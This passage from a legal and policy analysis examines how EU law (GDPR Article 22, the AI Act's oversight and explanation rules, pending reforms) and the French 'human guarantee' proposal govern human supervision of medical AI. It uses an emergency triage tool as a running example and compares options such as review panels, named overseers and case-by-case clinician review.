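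There are good reasons to distinguish the two situations. The CJEU tied its concern about a gap in protection to a three-party arrangement. A hospital that runs its own triage software and treats the patient is answerable for both the score and the decision, so the patient knows whom to ask. The gap could reappear if a regional agency calculated risk scores and sent them to family doctors, or if a vendor refused to tell the hospital how its model worked. A doctor can also examine the patient, whereas the banks seem to have had little reason to look beyond a low score.

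The rate of agreement is a weak test on its own. Suppose nurses keep the recommended urgency level for 97 of every 100 patients. They may be accepting recommendations without checking them, or they may be assessing each patient carefully and finding that the software is usually right. If the rate alone decided whether the prohibition applied, a rule meant to protect patients would be more likely to catch an accurate tool under careful supervision than a bad tool that nurses often overrule.

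A better test comes from the guidelines that EU data protection authorities revised in 2018 and the CJEU cited in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. They require meaningful involvement by a person who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. To meet this test, a hospital would need evidence of what its staff actually do. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and neither the guidelines nor *SCHUFA* specifies how much checking is enough. Some readings are strict, such as Renner and colleagues' view on unreviewed screening results.

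### How a medical system becomes high-risk

The AI Act reserves its main oversight duties for high-risk systems. A medical system can enter this category in two ways.

An AI system can be classed as high-risk through product law. This applies if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require an independent body to assess it before sale. Most software that supplies information for diagnosis or treatment decisions needs such an assessment, so the scan-reading tool in the emergency department would normally be high-risk.

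In July 2026 an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A safety component must now be intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, which excludes functions that only add convenience or efficiency. The change matters for AI built into a larger device, such as a program that schedules a scanner's maintenance, but makes little difference to diagnostic software that is itself the device.

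The other way is through a list of uses in Annex III of the Act. It covers systems for triaging emergency patients, classifying emergency calls and setting priorities for sending ambulances. It also covers systems that public authorities, or organizations acting for them, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public services, including health care. A provider, meaning whoever develops a system and puts it on the market, can claim an exemption if a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work. But a system that profiles people can't be exempted, and a triage score profiles patients by evaluating their health.

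It is uncertain how European law would classify the care-program software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. A public health service that used similar software to decide who qualifies for extra nursing would probably be using a listed system, but a private clinic that used it to invite patients into a voluntary program might not be. The manufacturer could also argue that the software isn't a medical device because forecasting spending has no medical purpose. A points table whose rules people wrote by hand may fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI requires some ability to infer how to produce an output. The GDPR still applies in all these cases if the software uses personal data.

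### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 tells providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's online text of *Article 14* lists five things that a system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
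- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The article requires that people have these abilities but doesn't specify how often they must use them. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Some uses may therefore need only a person who watches the system and can step in, while others need someone to confirm each result.

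The only explicit rule about checking individual results concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Legislators required case-by-case review here but not for medicine, which is a fairly strong argument that Article 14 doesn't require a clinician to approve every output. Proportionality could still lead to that requirement for a dangerous system.

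Article 26 covers the deployer, meaning anyone who uses the system under their own authority, such as a hospital. The European Commission's online text of *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. RTR's *Deployer obligations*, a guide from the Austrian regulator, explains that the deployer supplies the people who carry out oversight, using tools supplied by the provider. Deployers that control the input data must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative. All deployers must monitor the system and keep its logs, and those using a listed system to make or assist decisions about people must tell the people concerned.

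The Act's requirements for "authority" and "support" are the demanding ones. A nurse who can technically change an urgency level but has to justify every change to a manager has little authority in practice, and one with thirty seconds per patient may lack support. The Act sets no minimum time, staffing level or rate of overrides, so a hospital has to judge these for itself and defend its judgment if a regulator asks.

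The Omnibus weakened the general duty to train staff about AI. Organizations previously had to ensure that their employees had a sufficient level of AI literacy, and now they must take measures to support it. Article 26 still separately requires that overseers be trained.

The other change makes it easier to audit systems for discrimination. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers. A hospital checking whether its triage tool gives patients from an ethnic group too low a priority now has a clearer legal basis for using data on ethnicity, if the audit strictly requires it.

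### The right to an explanation and its gap

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on a high-risk system's output. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's right to an explanation, this right also applies when a person made the decision with the software's help.

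The Article 86 right covers only systems on the Annex III list, so it excludes systems that are high-risk solely because they are medical devices. It also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides a right to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program on algorithms and society, interprets this exception to include the GDPR right. The table applies both laws to the two tools in the emergency department, assuming that the scan-reading software is a medical device and not a listed use.

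| How the decision is made | Guaranteed explanation under the GDPR | Explanation under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Triage software assigns the urgency level alone | Yes | Gives way to the GDPR |
| A nurse assigns the level after seeing the software's recommendation | No, if the nurse's involvement is meaningful | Yes |
| Scan-reading software clears a patient alone | Yes | No |
| A radiologist reports on the scan after seeing the software's flags | No, if the radiologist's involvement is meaningful | No |

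The last row describes the most ordinary use of medical AI. The patient can still ask the radiologist about the diagnosis, and national law on patients' rights may require an answer. But neither EU provision guarantees that the patient will be told what the software contributed. The patient's claim to this information under the GDPR weakens as the human review improves, and Article 86 doesn't provide a right to it for medical devices.

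### Dates and pending changes

Articles 14 and 26 don't yet apply. The National Law Review reports that the Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For uses listed in Annex III, including emergency triage, the start date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For systems covered by product law, including medical devices, it moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. A triage tool that is both a listed use and a medical device seems to face the December 2027 date. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline.

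The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify a listed system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether a patient could use the right before then. In the meantime, Article 22 of the GDPR is the main EU rule requiring human involvement in these decisions.

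The European Commission's proposal to revise the medical device regulations, published on December 16, 2025, could remove medical devices from most of the AI Act before the product-law date. It would move those regulations from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the Act's list of product laws, as the Omnibus has already done for machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the machinery change, explains that only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly after such a move. For machinery, the Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the machinery law itself. Human oversight of devices could survive in a similar way, depending on what the device rules said.

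Trevino writes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that the proposal also relaxes the classification of certain devices. This could matter even if the regulations stayed in Section A, because a device that no longer needed an independent assessment would no longer be high-risk through product law.

TÜV-Verband warned in September, in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), that the reform would in effect remove the whole sector from the AI Act. TÜV-Verband represents German testing organizations, which have a commercial interest in keeping independent assessments, but its description of the legal effect is broadly fair. The European Parliament's health committee has since approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The member states agreed on their own position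 on December 8, 2026, and TÜV-Verband criticized it the same day, in *Medizinprodukte*, for lowering safety requirements for AI. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text.

Emergency triage would probably remain high-risk after such a reform, because Annex III also lists it. The scan-reading tool is not listed there, so it would not have this second basis for high-risk status. The Omnibus itself allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act duties for devices where device law already provides equivalent protection.

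The other pending proposal, which the Commission made in November 2025 as part of a separate omnibus on data rules, would amend Article 22 of the GDPR. It would replace the wording about a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of situations in which such decisions are allowed. The three exceptions would remain. The main change is that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. This would help lenders and insurers more than hospitals, because the stricter rule for health data would stay in place.

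### One triage score under both laws

The woman with the headache in the earlier example has an estimated 12% risk of needing critical care, which is below the 15% threshold, so the software recommends level 3 and she waits. The legal requirements depend on how the department uses that recommendation. The AI Act duties below will apply from December 2027.

In one arrangement, the software enters level 3 by itself, and a senior nurse watches the whole queue on a screen and can move patients up. This probably meets all three conditions of Article 22, because the urgency level is a decision, nobody assessed her before it took effect, and a long wait with a possible brain hemorrhage affects her significantly. The hospital would need her explicit consent or a law that authorizes automated triage using health data. It would also have to provide someone who can review her case, listen to her and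 change the level. The GDPR's general deadline for responding to such requests is one month, although organizations must act without undue delay, so a right to contest a triage decision is little use unless someone who can change it is in the department.

The AI Act might permit the same arrangement. The provider would have to give the senior nurse a display that makes the recommendations understandable, a way to override them and a way to stop the system. The hospital would have to choose someone who knows the tool's weaknesses, train that person and give them enough authority and time to act. Article 14 doesn't rule out having one nurse watch forty patients, though it is open to dispute whether that is proportionate to the risk.

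In a second arrangement, the triage nurse examines the woman, sees the recommendation and enters a level. Article 22 no longer applies if the nurse is competent, is free to choose another level, and considers the relevant facts, such as how suddenly the headache began. The AI Act still applies in full. The nurse can be the assigned overseer, but the hospital also has to monitor how the tool performs over time, which can't be done from a single patient's case.

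In the difficult arrangement, the nurse has to confirm each level but does so in two seconds. On paper, this is identical to the second arrangement. Under the GDPR guidelines, the confirmation would probably count as a token gesture, and Article 22 would apply as if the software had acted alone. The hospital may also have failed to provide the support that Article 26 of the AI Act requires. A patient would have trouble proving either point without the system's logs.

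These provisions cover the 15% threshold less thoroughly than its effect warrants. Article 22 becomes relevant only once the software applies the threshold to a patient, and Article 14 concerns oversight while the system is in use. Other parts of the AI Act require the provider to manage risks and check its data during development, but they don't require a clinician or a patient representative to approve the balance between missed emergencies and false alarms. If the hospital can adjust the threshold, it chooses the value itself but must stay within the provider's instructions.

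### Neither law creates a guarantor

Neither law establishes an office of human guarantor. The GDPR requires many organizations to appoint a data protection officer, but that officer monitors compliance with data protection law and has no role in judging whether a triage level was medically right. Any employee with the power to reconsider the decision can satisfy the GDPR's right to human intervention.

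Article 26 comes closer to the proposal for a human guarantor, because it requires hospitals to assign oversight to people. But it gives those people no title, independence or duty to report, and it doesn't require a panel to re-examine past cases. It also doesn't make them personally answerable for harm, which national liability law and the EU's product liability rules still govern. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces a clause that leaves deployers free to organize their own resources and activities. French supporters of the human guarantee, some of whom see it as the origin of Article 14, would like hospitals to appoint a guarantor or a panel. A hospital could do so under this clause, but it could also divide the work among the nurses on each shift.

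## The case for a human guarantor at the main steps

EU law leaves each hospital to work out who supervises its algorithms and how. Since 2017, Ethik-IA, a French group of researchers and health professionals, has argued for a more specific arrangement called the human guarantee (*garantie humaine*), in which a designated guarantor is responsible for supervision at the critical points. The proposal's best-known advocate is Ethik-IA's cofounder David Gruson, who has taught genetics law in Paris.

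### Supervision at critical points

In *Pilotage par les données et l'IA en santé*, Gruson argues for supervising the algorithm both while developers are building it and after hospitals start using it. Under his proposal, health professionals, patients and developers would discuss where the critical points are and put human supervision there. He rejects a human check at every step because he thinks it would block innovation.

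For the triage software in the emergency department, the main steps might be choosing the outcome that the model predicts, setting the threshold between levels 2 and 3, testing the software on the hospital's own past patients, making each major update, and regularly reviewing completed cases. When setting the threshold, a doctor and a patient representative could ask how many extra alerts the department would accept to avoid missing one brain hemorrhage. Their answer would probably matter more to the woman with the headache than a nurse's two-second look at her score.

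The claim about blocking innovation is more convincing for some tools than for others. If a nurse spends two minutes checking each of 20,000 triage recommendations a year, the checks take about 670 hours, less than half of one full-time job. Many departments could afford that. But an insulin pump that adjusts the dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and nobody could check them all. A better reason to concentrate on critical points is that checking recommendations one at a time misses some faults. A nurse could spend all 670 hours on these checks without discovering that the model missed emergencies more often in one ethnic group.

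Supporters of the human guarantee also worry that an algorithm may benefit patients as a group while harming some individuals. In a hypothetical case, an update to the triage model correctly moves 30 more patients a year to the front of the queue but wrongly sends five people with a rare condition to the back. Overall results improve, but those five people are worse off. *Systèmes d'information en santé ; intelligence artificielle et Garantie Humaine* argues that human oversight of the treatments an algorithm recommends or chooses is essential to protect the individual's interests.

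French ethics bodies haven't always put the individual first. *Diagnostic Médical et Intelligence Artificielle* (2022), a joint opinion of the national committees for bioethics (CCNE) and digital ethics (CNPEN), discusses building ethics into a system's design and gives the example of favoring algorithms that put the interest of the greatest number before minority interests. A guarantor who had to approve the triage update would need to choose between these positions, and the principle of human guarantee doesn't settle which is right.

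### Five principles and a second opinion

Gruson (2019), in *Ethics and artificial intelligence in healthcare, towards positive regulation*, sets out five principles that Ethik-IA presented in February 2018:

- Patients must know in advance that their care will involve AI, and the AI must not replace the process of obtaining their consent. Vulnerable people may need extra protection, such as help from someone they trust.
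- People must regularly check the treatment options that the AI proposes, using both random and targeted checks. A patient or a professional must also be able to ask for a second medical opinion from a human.
- Rules on processing large amounts of health data should become stricter as the data become more sensitive.
- Health professions need help to adapt, and part of the money that AI saves should pay for training and new kinds of jobs.
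- An independent outside body should supervise compliance and regularly study the effects of AI and robots on health care.

Ethik-IA thought that only two changes needed legislation, a wider duty to inform patients and a general principle of human guarantee, and that good-practice standards could cover most of the rest. Gruson warned that if France was too restrictive, its doctors and patients would turn to tools designed elsewhere, which France couldn't regulate ethically. This argument is weaker for medical devices, which foreign manufacturers can sell in Europe only if they meet EU rules, than for general-purpose chatbots, which a doctor can open in a browser without the hospital's involvement.

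The second opinion could come by telemedicine. If software labels a skin lesion benign and the patient has doubts, a dermatologist in another city could examine the same photograph. Gruson developed this idea with the French telemedicine society. He expected diagnosis by algorithm to become the norm eventually, making human diagnosis a specialist service that France could export. *IA et santé* (2024), from the French think tank Terra Nova, takes up the proposal for both telemedicine and remote radiology. It recommends that specialists follow a rigorous protocol that leaves a record of their checks.

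A second opinion is the part of the proposal that best protects an individual, but someone has to ask for it. A patient who receives a falsely reassuring result from the software has little reason to ask, and one who doesn't know that software was involved can't question its role. The woman with the headache might sit in the waiting room for an hour without learning that she was sent there because of a score.

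### How a panel would review past cases

Gruson proposed that a hospital or a local area set up a human guarantee panel of doctors, other health professionals and patient representatives. The panel would re-examine medical files after treatment, review the options the algorithm had recommended or chosen, and check that the algorithm remained medically effective and ethically responsible as it kept learning. Later versions of the proposal include developers, who can explain and repair faults but may not be eager to find them.

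Gruson doesn't set out a full procedure in either article. A panel following his principles could work like this:

1. The hospital records what data the algorithm used, what it recommended, what the clinician did and what happened to the patient.
2. Staff draw a sample of past cases, some at random and some because they look suspicious.
3. Clinicians on the panel judge each case, preferably before they see the software's answer, and then compare the two.
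4. The whole panel looks for patterns and considers whether the cause is the data, the threshold, the model or the way staff use it.
5. The panel sends its findings to whoever can correct the fault, and checks later whether the correction worked.

The choice of cases in step 2 largely determines what the panel can discover. Suppose the triage software rates 2% of patients as less urgent than they are, and the panel reads 50 random files every three months. Each sample will contain one error on average, but has a 36% chance of containing none (0.98^50). The panel therefore can't conclude that the tool is safe just because it finds no errors at one meeting.

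A disparity between groups is harder to find. Suppose a minority group makes up a tenth of patients, and the error rate is 6% in that group and about 1.6% among everyone else. If the panel reads 200 files a year, about 20 will be from the minority group. It can expect roughly one error in that group and three outside it, too few to show that the minority's risk is almost four times as high. If the panel reads 100 files from each group instead, it can expect about six errors against one or two. That difference could still be due to chance, but it would be a good reason to analyze the hospital's full records.

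The panel could also use targeted sampling, requesting the file of every patient whom the software placed in levels 3 to 5 and who needed intensive care within two days. The panel would find many of the most harmful mistakes while reading few files. It couldn't measure how often the software errs this way, because it would have selected the files for their bad outcomes. It would also miss harms that leave no obvious event in the record, such as wrongful exclusion from a care program, unless it sampled rejected patients too.

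Gruson describes the panel's task but not its powers, so it is less certain what the panel could change. A hospital could let its panel lower an adjustable threshold within the manufacturer's instructions, restrict the tool to certain patients, or suspend it. If the fault lies in the training data or in the outcome the model predicts, usually only the manufacturer can correct it, so the panel has to persuade the manufacturer to act or ask the hospital to stop using the product. If the panel can only make recommendations, a serious fault it finds could go uncorrected.

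The most serious objection to panels is that they review cases after the harm. With 20,000 patients a year and an error rate of 2%, about 100 patients receive too low a level in the three months between meetings. Even a panel that works perfectly can't help those patients, though it may protect later ones. Supporters can reply that a trial on past records could reveal the fault before the tool is used, and that a patient or nurse can request a second opinion at any time. This reply is reasonable if the hospital runs such trials and offers second opinions in addition to holding panels. A hospital that sets up only a panel still needs someone who can notice a sudden failure and stop the tool that day.

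### What French law adopted

France revises its bioethics law periodically, after consulting the national ethics committee (CCNE). In opinion 129, published in September 2018, the committee asked Parliament to write the human guarantee into law. Its version, which Gruson reprints, was broader than Ethik-IA's. It covered every use of digital technology in health care and gave patients the right to reach, at any time, a person who could give them all the information about their care.

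On other matters the committee wanted as few enforceable rules as possible. It argued that blocking useful technology through regulation would itself be unethical, and suggested that the national health authority (HAS) oversee softer standards. Its opinion 130, on large-scale health data, also endorsed the human guarantee. When Gruson spoke to an Assemblée nationale inquiry before the revision, he adopted the chairman's phrase "third way" for this combination of openness to innovation and ethical regulation.

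Parliament gave the resulting article little attention. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Derrière la PMA se cache l'IA* reports that assisted reproduction dominated coverage of the bill. Of the eleven amendments to the AI article that the newspaper counted late in the process, seven fell and four were inadmissible. An earlier draft included a much stronger rule that no medical decision could rest solely on an algorithm. Removing that rule was one stated aim of an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, and the final law doesn't contain it.

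Article 17 of the law of August 2, 2021 added Article L4001-3 to the public health code. It applies when a health professional uses a medical device whose algorithm has learned from large-scale data for prevention, diagnosis or care. The article has three main requirements:

- The professional must make sure that the patient knows about the algorithm and, where relevant, about the interpretation it produced.
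- The professionals concerned must know that the algorithm is in use, and have access to the patient data it used and the results.
- Developers must make sure that users can understand how it works.

The words "human guarantee" appear in the bill's explanatory documents but not in the law, as Gruson acknowledges. He argues that the law still puts parts of the principle into practice, because professionals need information and access before they can supervise. The lawyer Cécile Théard-Jallu goes further, saying in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Quelle responsabilité pour le médecin* that the legal article establishes the principle, so that people keep control of the machine.

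In OPECST's *Examen du rapport d'information sur l'évaluation de la loi bioéthique de 2021* (2026), the record of a meeting of Parliament's science and technology office, the rapporteur Gérard Leseul gives a more modest reading of the law, explaining that it only gave patients and professionals a right to information. This reading fits the text better. A radiologist who can open the software's results can check them, but Article L4001-3 doesn't require the radiologist to do so, nor does it require a panel, a review of past cases or a second opinion.

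The article's scope is also narrow. It excludes risk scores based on points tables that doctors wrote by hand, because these involve no learning from large-scale data. It also excludes general-purpose chatbots that nobody markets as medical devices, although OPECST heard that a growing number of professionals consult chatbots, especially about prescriptions. The article might not cover the US care-program software either, since that software may not count as a medical device.

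Under the law, a ministerial order was to specify which devices were covered and how professionals should use them, after the HAS and the data protection authority had given their opinions. The health ministry was still drafting the implementing texts in February 2026. The rapporteurs didn't mention the order when they presented their findings on AI that June, almost five years after the law.

The 2022 joint opinion of the CCNE and CNPEN (CCNE opinion 141) moved closer to mandatory supervision. The committees state that every AI system for medical diagnosis must be under human control and that its results must be explainable. They also want regulators to evaluate whether a product improves care, as well as whether it is safe enough to sell. Both committees adopted the opinion unanimously, but it doesn't bind hospitals or manufacturers.

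The next revision of the bioethics law is due in 2028. *L'évaluation de l'application de la loi n° 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021* (Leseul, Berthet and colleagues, 2026) makes six recommendations on AI: European technological independence, wider use of good-practice guidance, more training, regular reassessment of the rules on medical liability, better methods of evaluating AI, and an annual summary of how French authorities enforce the AI Act in health care. The recommendations do not include writing the human guarantee into law or requiring panels, although Leseul listed effective human control among the ethical conditions for using AI.

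A public consultation in the first half of 2026 also covered AI and health, as one of ten themes. CCNE (2026) cautions that the resulting report summarizes contributions, that the participants don't represent the population, and that the CCNE takes no position in it. The consultation's citizens' committee discussed genomics and restraint in the use of medical care, but not AI. The CCNE's president told the Assemblée nationale in June that the CCNE would publish its own positions in an opinion in November 2026.

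### The idea in international principles

The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the idea more faithfully than the French Parliament did. Its 2021 guidance, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, uses the term "human warranty" and presents it as a way to assign responsibility. Like Gruson, the WHO calls for human supervision at points upstream and downstream of the algorithm, and wants professionals, patients and designers to identify the critical points together. The wording is so similar that the idea almost certainly came from France. "Warranty" is an unfortunate translation because it suggests a seller's promise about a product, while the WHO means evaluation by patients and clinicians.

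The WHO put more emphasis on outside checks in its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which can process text, images and other kinds of data. It recommends that independent third parties audit these models after release if they are used on a large scale, and publish results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability. Such an audit could find disparities that a panel reading 200 files would miss, but neither WHO document is binding.

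UNESCO's 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* asks member states to ensure that people always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. This is stricter than supervision at critical points and closer to case-by-case review. The Recommendation also states that human oversight can include public oversight as well as supervision by individuals. Panels with patient representatives could contribute to public oversight.

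The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, will bind the states that ratify it. They must ensure transparency and oversight suited to the context and risk, but may choose the method, so a state could comply without creating guarantors. In a 2022 report to the Council of Europe on AI and the doctor-patient relationship, Brent Mittelstadt warns of automation bias, loss of skills and displaced liability. These risks are particularly relevant if the guarantor is the doctor who uses the tool every day.

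Gruson also sees the human guarantee in the EU's AI Act. He uses the French term to translate "human oversight" in the draft of Article 14. He finds that the draft article includes the two main elements of Ethik-IA's methods since 2017, informing users and supervising the system during both design and use. Leseul likewise told OPECST that French ethical thinking had helped shape the European framework.

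The French proposal could have had some influence, since Ethik-IA presented its principles more than a year before the European Commission's expert group published its final guidelines in April 2019. But Article 14 resembles those guidelines much more closely than it resembles the French proposal. Both the guidelines and Article 14 describe, in similar words, a person who can decide not to use a system in a particular situation and can override its decisions. The Commission also cited the guidelines as a basis for the requirements in its 2021 proposal for the Act. Article 14 contains none of the distinctive French elements, such as a panel or a right to a second opinion, and its official French title is *Contrôle humain*. French advocates may have made European lawmakers more receptive to human oversight, but the expert guidelines are the more likely source of Article 14.

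### Pilots, a label and few results

The human guarantee has had some practical use in France. Gruson reports that the HAS included it in a self-assessment form, published in October 2020, for manufacturers seeking public health insurance reimbursement for AI medical devices. Eleven pilot projects were reportedly under way by early 2023.

In February 2023, Ethik-IA and the Digital Medical Hub of the Paris public hospitals announced what they called the first label for the human guarantee of AI. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Bientôt un IA Act et une garantie humaine en santé*, the health minister, François Braun, welcomed the label and spoke of the need not to give up all human autonomy in action and decision. In the same article, Théard-Jallu asked who would check that companies and hospitals applied the guarantee, and whether France would create a new independent authority to do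 this.

There is little evidence that any of this has improved care. Gruson calls the principle "very operational", but his two articles give no example of an error that a panel found, a change that followed or an effect on patients. A label may show that a company has appointed a panel and keeps records, but that isn't evidence of better care, because a panel can meet on schedule and still overlook important faults.

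The best evidence for reviewing past cases comes from the studies of the US care programs and the Epic Sepsis Model, though these studies were unrelated to the human guarantee. But the researchers analyzed tens of thousands of records with statistical methods, so their success doesn't show that a committee reading a few dozen files would have noticed the same problems.

A useful trial would compare hospitals that have a panel with similar hospitals that use the same software without one. Researchers could introduce known faults into copies of past records and measure how many each hospital found and how quickly. They could also count how often the findings led to a change in the software or its use. Without such a comparison, a panel's report of no problems could mean either that the algorithm is good or that the panel missed its faults.

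The proposal's promoters also have commercial interests in its success. When he wrote his 2022 article, Gruson directed the health program at Luminess, a company that digitizes hospital records. The article describes how Luminess helps hospitals plan their use of AI, including its ethical regulation, and urges companies in the sector to adopt the human guarantee. Ethik-IA, which developed the principle, also helped to create the label. Someone with no stake in the label or the services should therefore evaluate the panels. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, and people who design a method are often the first to offer help with it.

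### Who should be the guarantor?

Ethik-IA's principles require human supervision but don't specify who should be responsible for it. The four main candidates differ most in when they can act and how many patients they see.

| Candidate | When they can act | What they can examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating clinician | Before the output affects the patient | One patient in detail | Little time and no view across patients |
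| Overseer named by the hospital | At any time while on duty | The tool's records across the hospital | Works for the organization that chose the tool |
| Human guarantee panel | At regular meetings, after treatment | A sample of files and outcomes | Slow, and likely to miss rare faults |
| Outside body | Before approval, at inspections and after incidents | Several hospitals or products | Far from daily care and short of staff |

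The treating clinician is the candidate closest to existing French practice. Leseul told OPECST that final responsibility must always remain with the professional, and Renner and colleagues note that professionals remain fully responsible when they use AI. The clinician is also the only one of the four candidates who routinely examines the patient. But a clinician can't answer for a threshold someone else chose or for training data only the manufacturer has seen, so making the clinician the sole guarantor would leave most of the critical points without one.

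An overseer named by the hospital could follow a tool from purchase to withdrawal. This could be a senior emergency doctor with a few hours a week for the task, access to the software's records and the authority to switch it off. Hospitals could build on the appointment the AI Act will require them to make anyway. The difficulty is independence, because a doctor who reports to the managers who bought the software may hesitate to tell them it doesn't work, especially if the department has already cut staff because of it.

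A panel is more independent if its patient representatives and some of its clinicians come from outside the department. It is also the only candidate that includes patients by design, and they have a legitimate interest in how a hospital balances missed emergencies against long waits. But a panel that meets four times a year can't respond to an urgent failure. A committee is also poorly suited to answering for the result, which is part of the guarantor's role, because each member can point to a collective decision.

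Ethik-IA's fifth principle calls for an outside body, and France has only part of one. The HAS assesses AI medical devices only when their manufacturers seek reimbursement. According to OPECST, these devices are a very small minority of the digital tools used in care. Leseul said the HAS could not evaluate every AI system but could influence them indirectly when it certifies hospitals and assesses medical procedures that use AI. An inspector could therefore ask a hospital for its panel's findings and for proof that the hospital acted on them, without examining each algorithm.

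For triage software, the most workable choice is probably a named overseer who reports to a panel and answers for the tool between the panel's meetings. The overseer could stop the software the day it failed, and the panel could use evidence from past cases to question the overseer's judgment. Nurses could still change an urgency level. The hospital would have to give the panel written authority to suspend the tool, because Article L4001-3 does not.

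## The case for a clinician deciding every case

A named overseer and a panel could stop a faulty triage tool, but neither would examine the woman with the headache. Supporters of case-by-case review think someone who has seen her should make each decision about her care, even the routine ones.

### Someone who has seen the patient

The simplest argument is that a clinician can get information the triage model doesn't have. The model uses only what the nurse has entered, such as a patient's age, vital signs and main complaint. The nurse can also see the patient flinch at the light, ask whether the pain came on within seconds, and notice that she seems more confused than she was ten minutes ago.

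Renner and colleagues apply similar reasoning to paperwork in the February 2026 draft of the French guide on AI in care. They advise against letting a medical secretary validate a consultation report written by AI, because someone who wasn't in the room can't tell which statements the software made up.

The argument that clinicians can perceive things software can't is getting weaker. Newer systems can analyze speech and images, and a chatbot can ask when the headache began. If this were the only reason for having a clinician decide every case, the requirement would become harder to defend with each new model.

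A second argument is that medical decisions depend on what the patient wants. Suppose the woman's scan shows an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery, that hasn't burst. Operating carries a risk now, while leaving it alone carries a smaller risk every year. Software may estimate both risks well, but the right choice also depends on how she feels about them, and she may not know until she has talked it over. Under the French public health code, patients make decisions about their health together with the professional. The software's estimates can inform that discussion, but the patient is left out if they are treated as the decision.

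The most durable argument is that a doctor has a duty of loyalty to each patient and can lose the right to practice for breaching it. A manufacturer's duty is instead to make a product that is safe enough across all its users, and the software itself has no duties. The French code of medical ethics forbids doctors to give up their professional independence in any form, and a doctor who simply passed on a program's decision would arguably be doing that.

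A person with a duty can also answer questions. If the woman asks why she has to wait, the nurse can give a reason, learn that the woman's sister died of a brain hemorrhage, and change the urgency level. Software may generate an accurate explanation alongside a score, but someone still needs the authority to act on what the woman says in response. Having a person to question matters even more because EU law does not guarantee her an explanation of what scan-reading software contributed to a radiologist's report.

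### Dignity, trust and talking to a person

The argument from dignity is that a process that treats people only as members of a statistical group should not make serious decisions about their bodies. If a model gives a woman a 12% risk, that figure describes what happened to patients who resembled her in the data. Whoever decides for her should at least consider whether she differs from them and recognize that the decision will affect her life.

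Doctors also reason from groups, as when a cardiologist prescribes a statin based on trials of thousands of other people. Few patients find it undignified for a laboratory machine to count their blood cells. Dignity is a strong reason to involve a person when a decision is grave, contested or dependent on the patient's values, such as withholding an operation. It gives little reason to have someone approve each small adjustment by an insulin pump, so it does not support requiring a clinician for every output.

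Keeping patients' trust is a more practical reason for a clinician to decide every case. HabiloMédias (2026), a Canadian media literacy organization, reports in a guide to AI in health that patients strongly believe AI should support professionals, not replace them. They want to keep human contact and for health workers to have the main responsibility for decisions. They also tend to forgive AI errors less readily than human ones. If so, a hospital that automates a decision could lose patients' confidence after one widely reported mistake, even if its doctors used to make more mistakes. These preferences are evidence of what patients will accept, but not of what is safest for them, and they may change as people get used to the technology.

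Patients may also want to speak to a person, particularly when the news is bad, and France's national ethics committee wanted them to have a right to do so. That right wouldn't require a clinician to make the decision, since a hospital could let software set the order of its scan queue and still have a doctor explain the wait to anyone who asked. To show that a clinician should also decide, supporters need the argument about duty, which is that the person explaining a decision must be able to change it for the conversation to be more than a courtesy.

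### Doctors' associations and patient groups

The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, adopted a statement on artificial and augmented intelligence at its general assembly in Porto in October 2025. The statement endorses the "physician in the loop" principle, under which doctors may use AI but a licensed physician stays involved and keeps final authority over the patient's care. The statement doesn't bind governments or hospitals.

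The principle is stricter than most uses of "human in the loop" because it specifies a profession. Neither a hospital manager nor a data scientist watching a dashboard would satisfy it. On its most natural reading, it also requires a doctor to decide before an output takes effect, so it would not be met if a doctor could have canceled an automated decision but didn't notice it.

The American Medical Association has taken a similar view of insurance, calling in 2023 for insurers to have a person examine the patient's records before denying care. Doctors' associations have an interest in keeping doctors in charge of decisions, much as the promoters of human guarantee panels have an interest in panels. But the associations also represent the people who will have to do the reviews and may be blamed when a review goes wrong.

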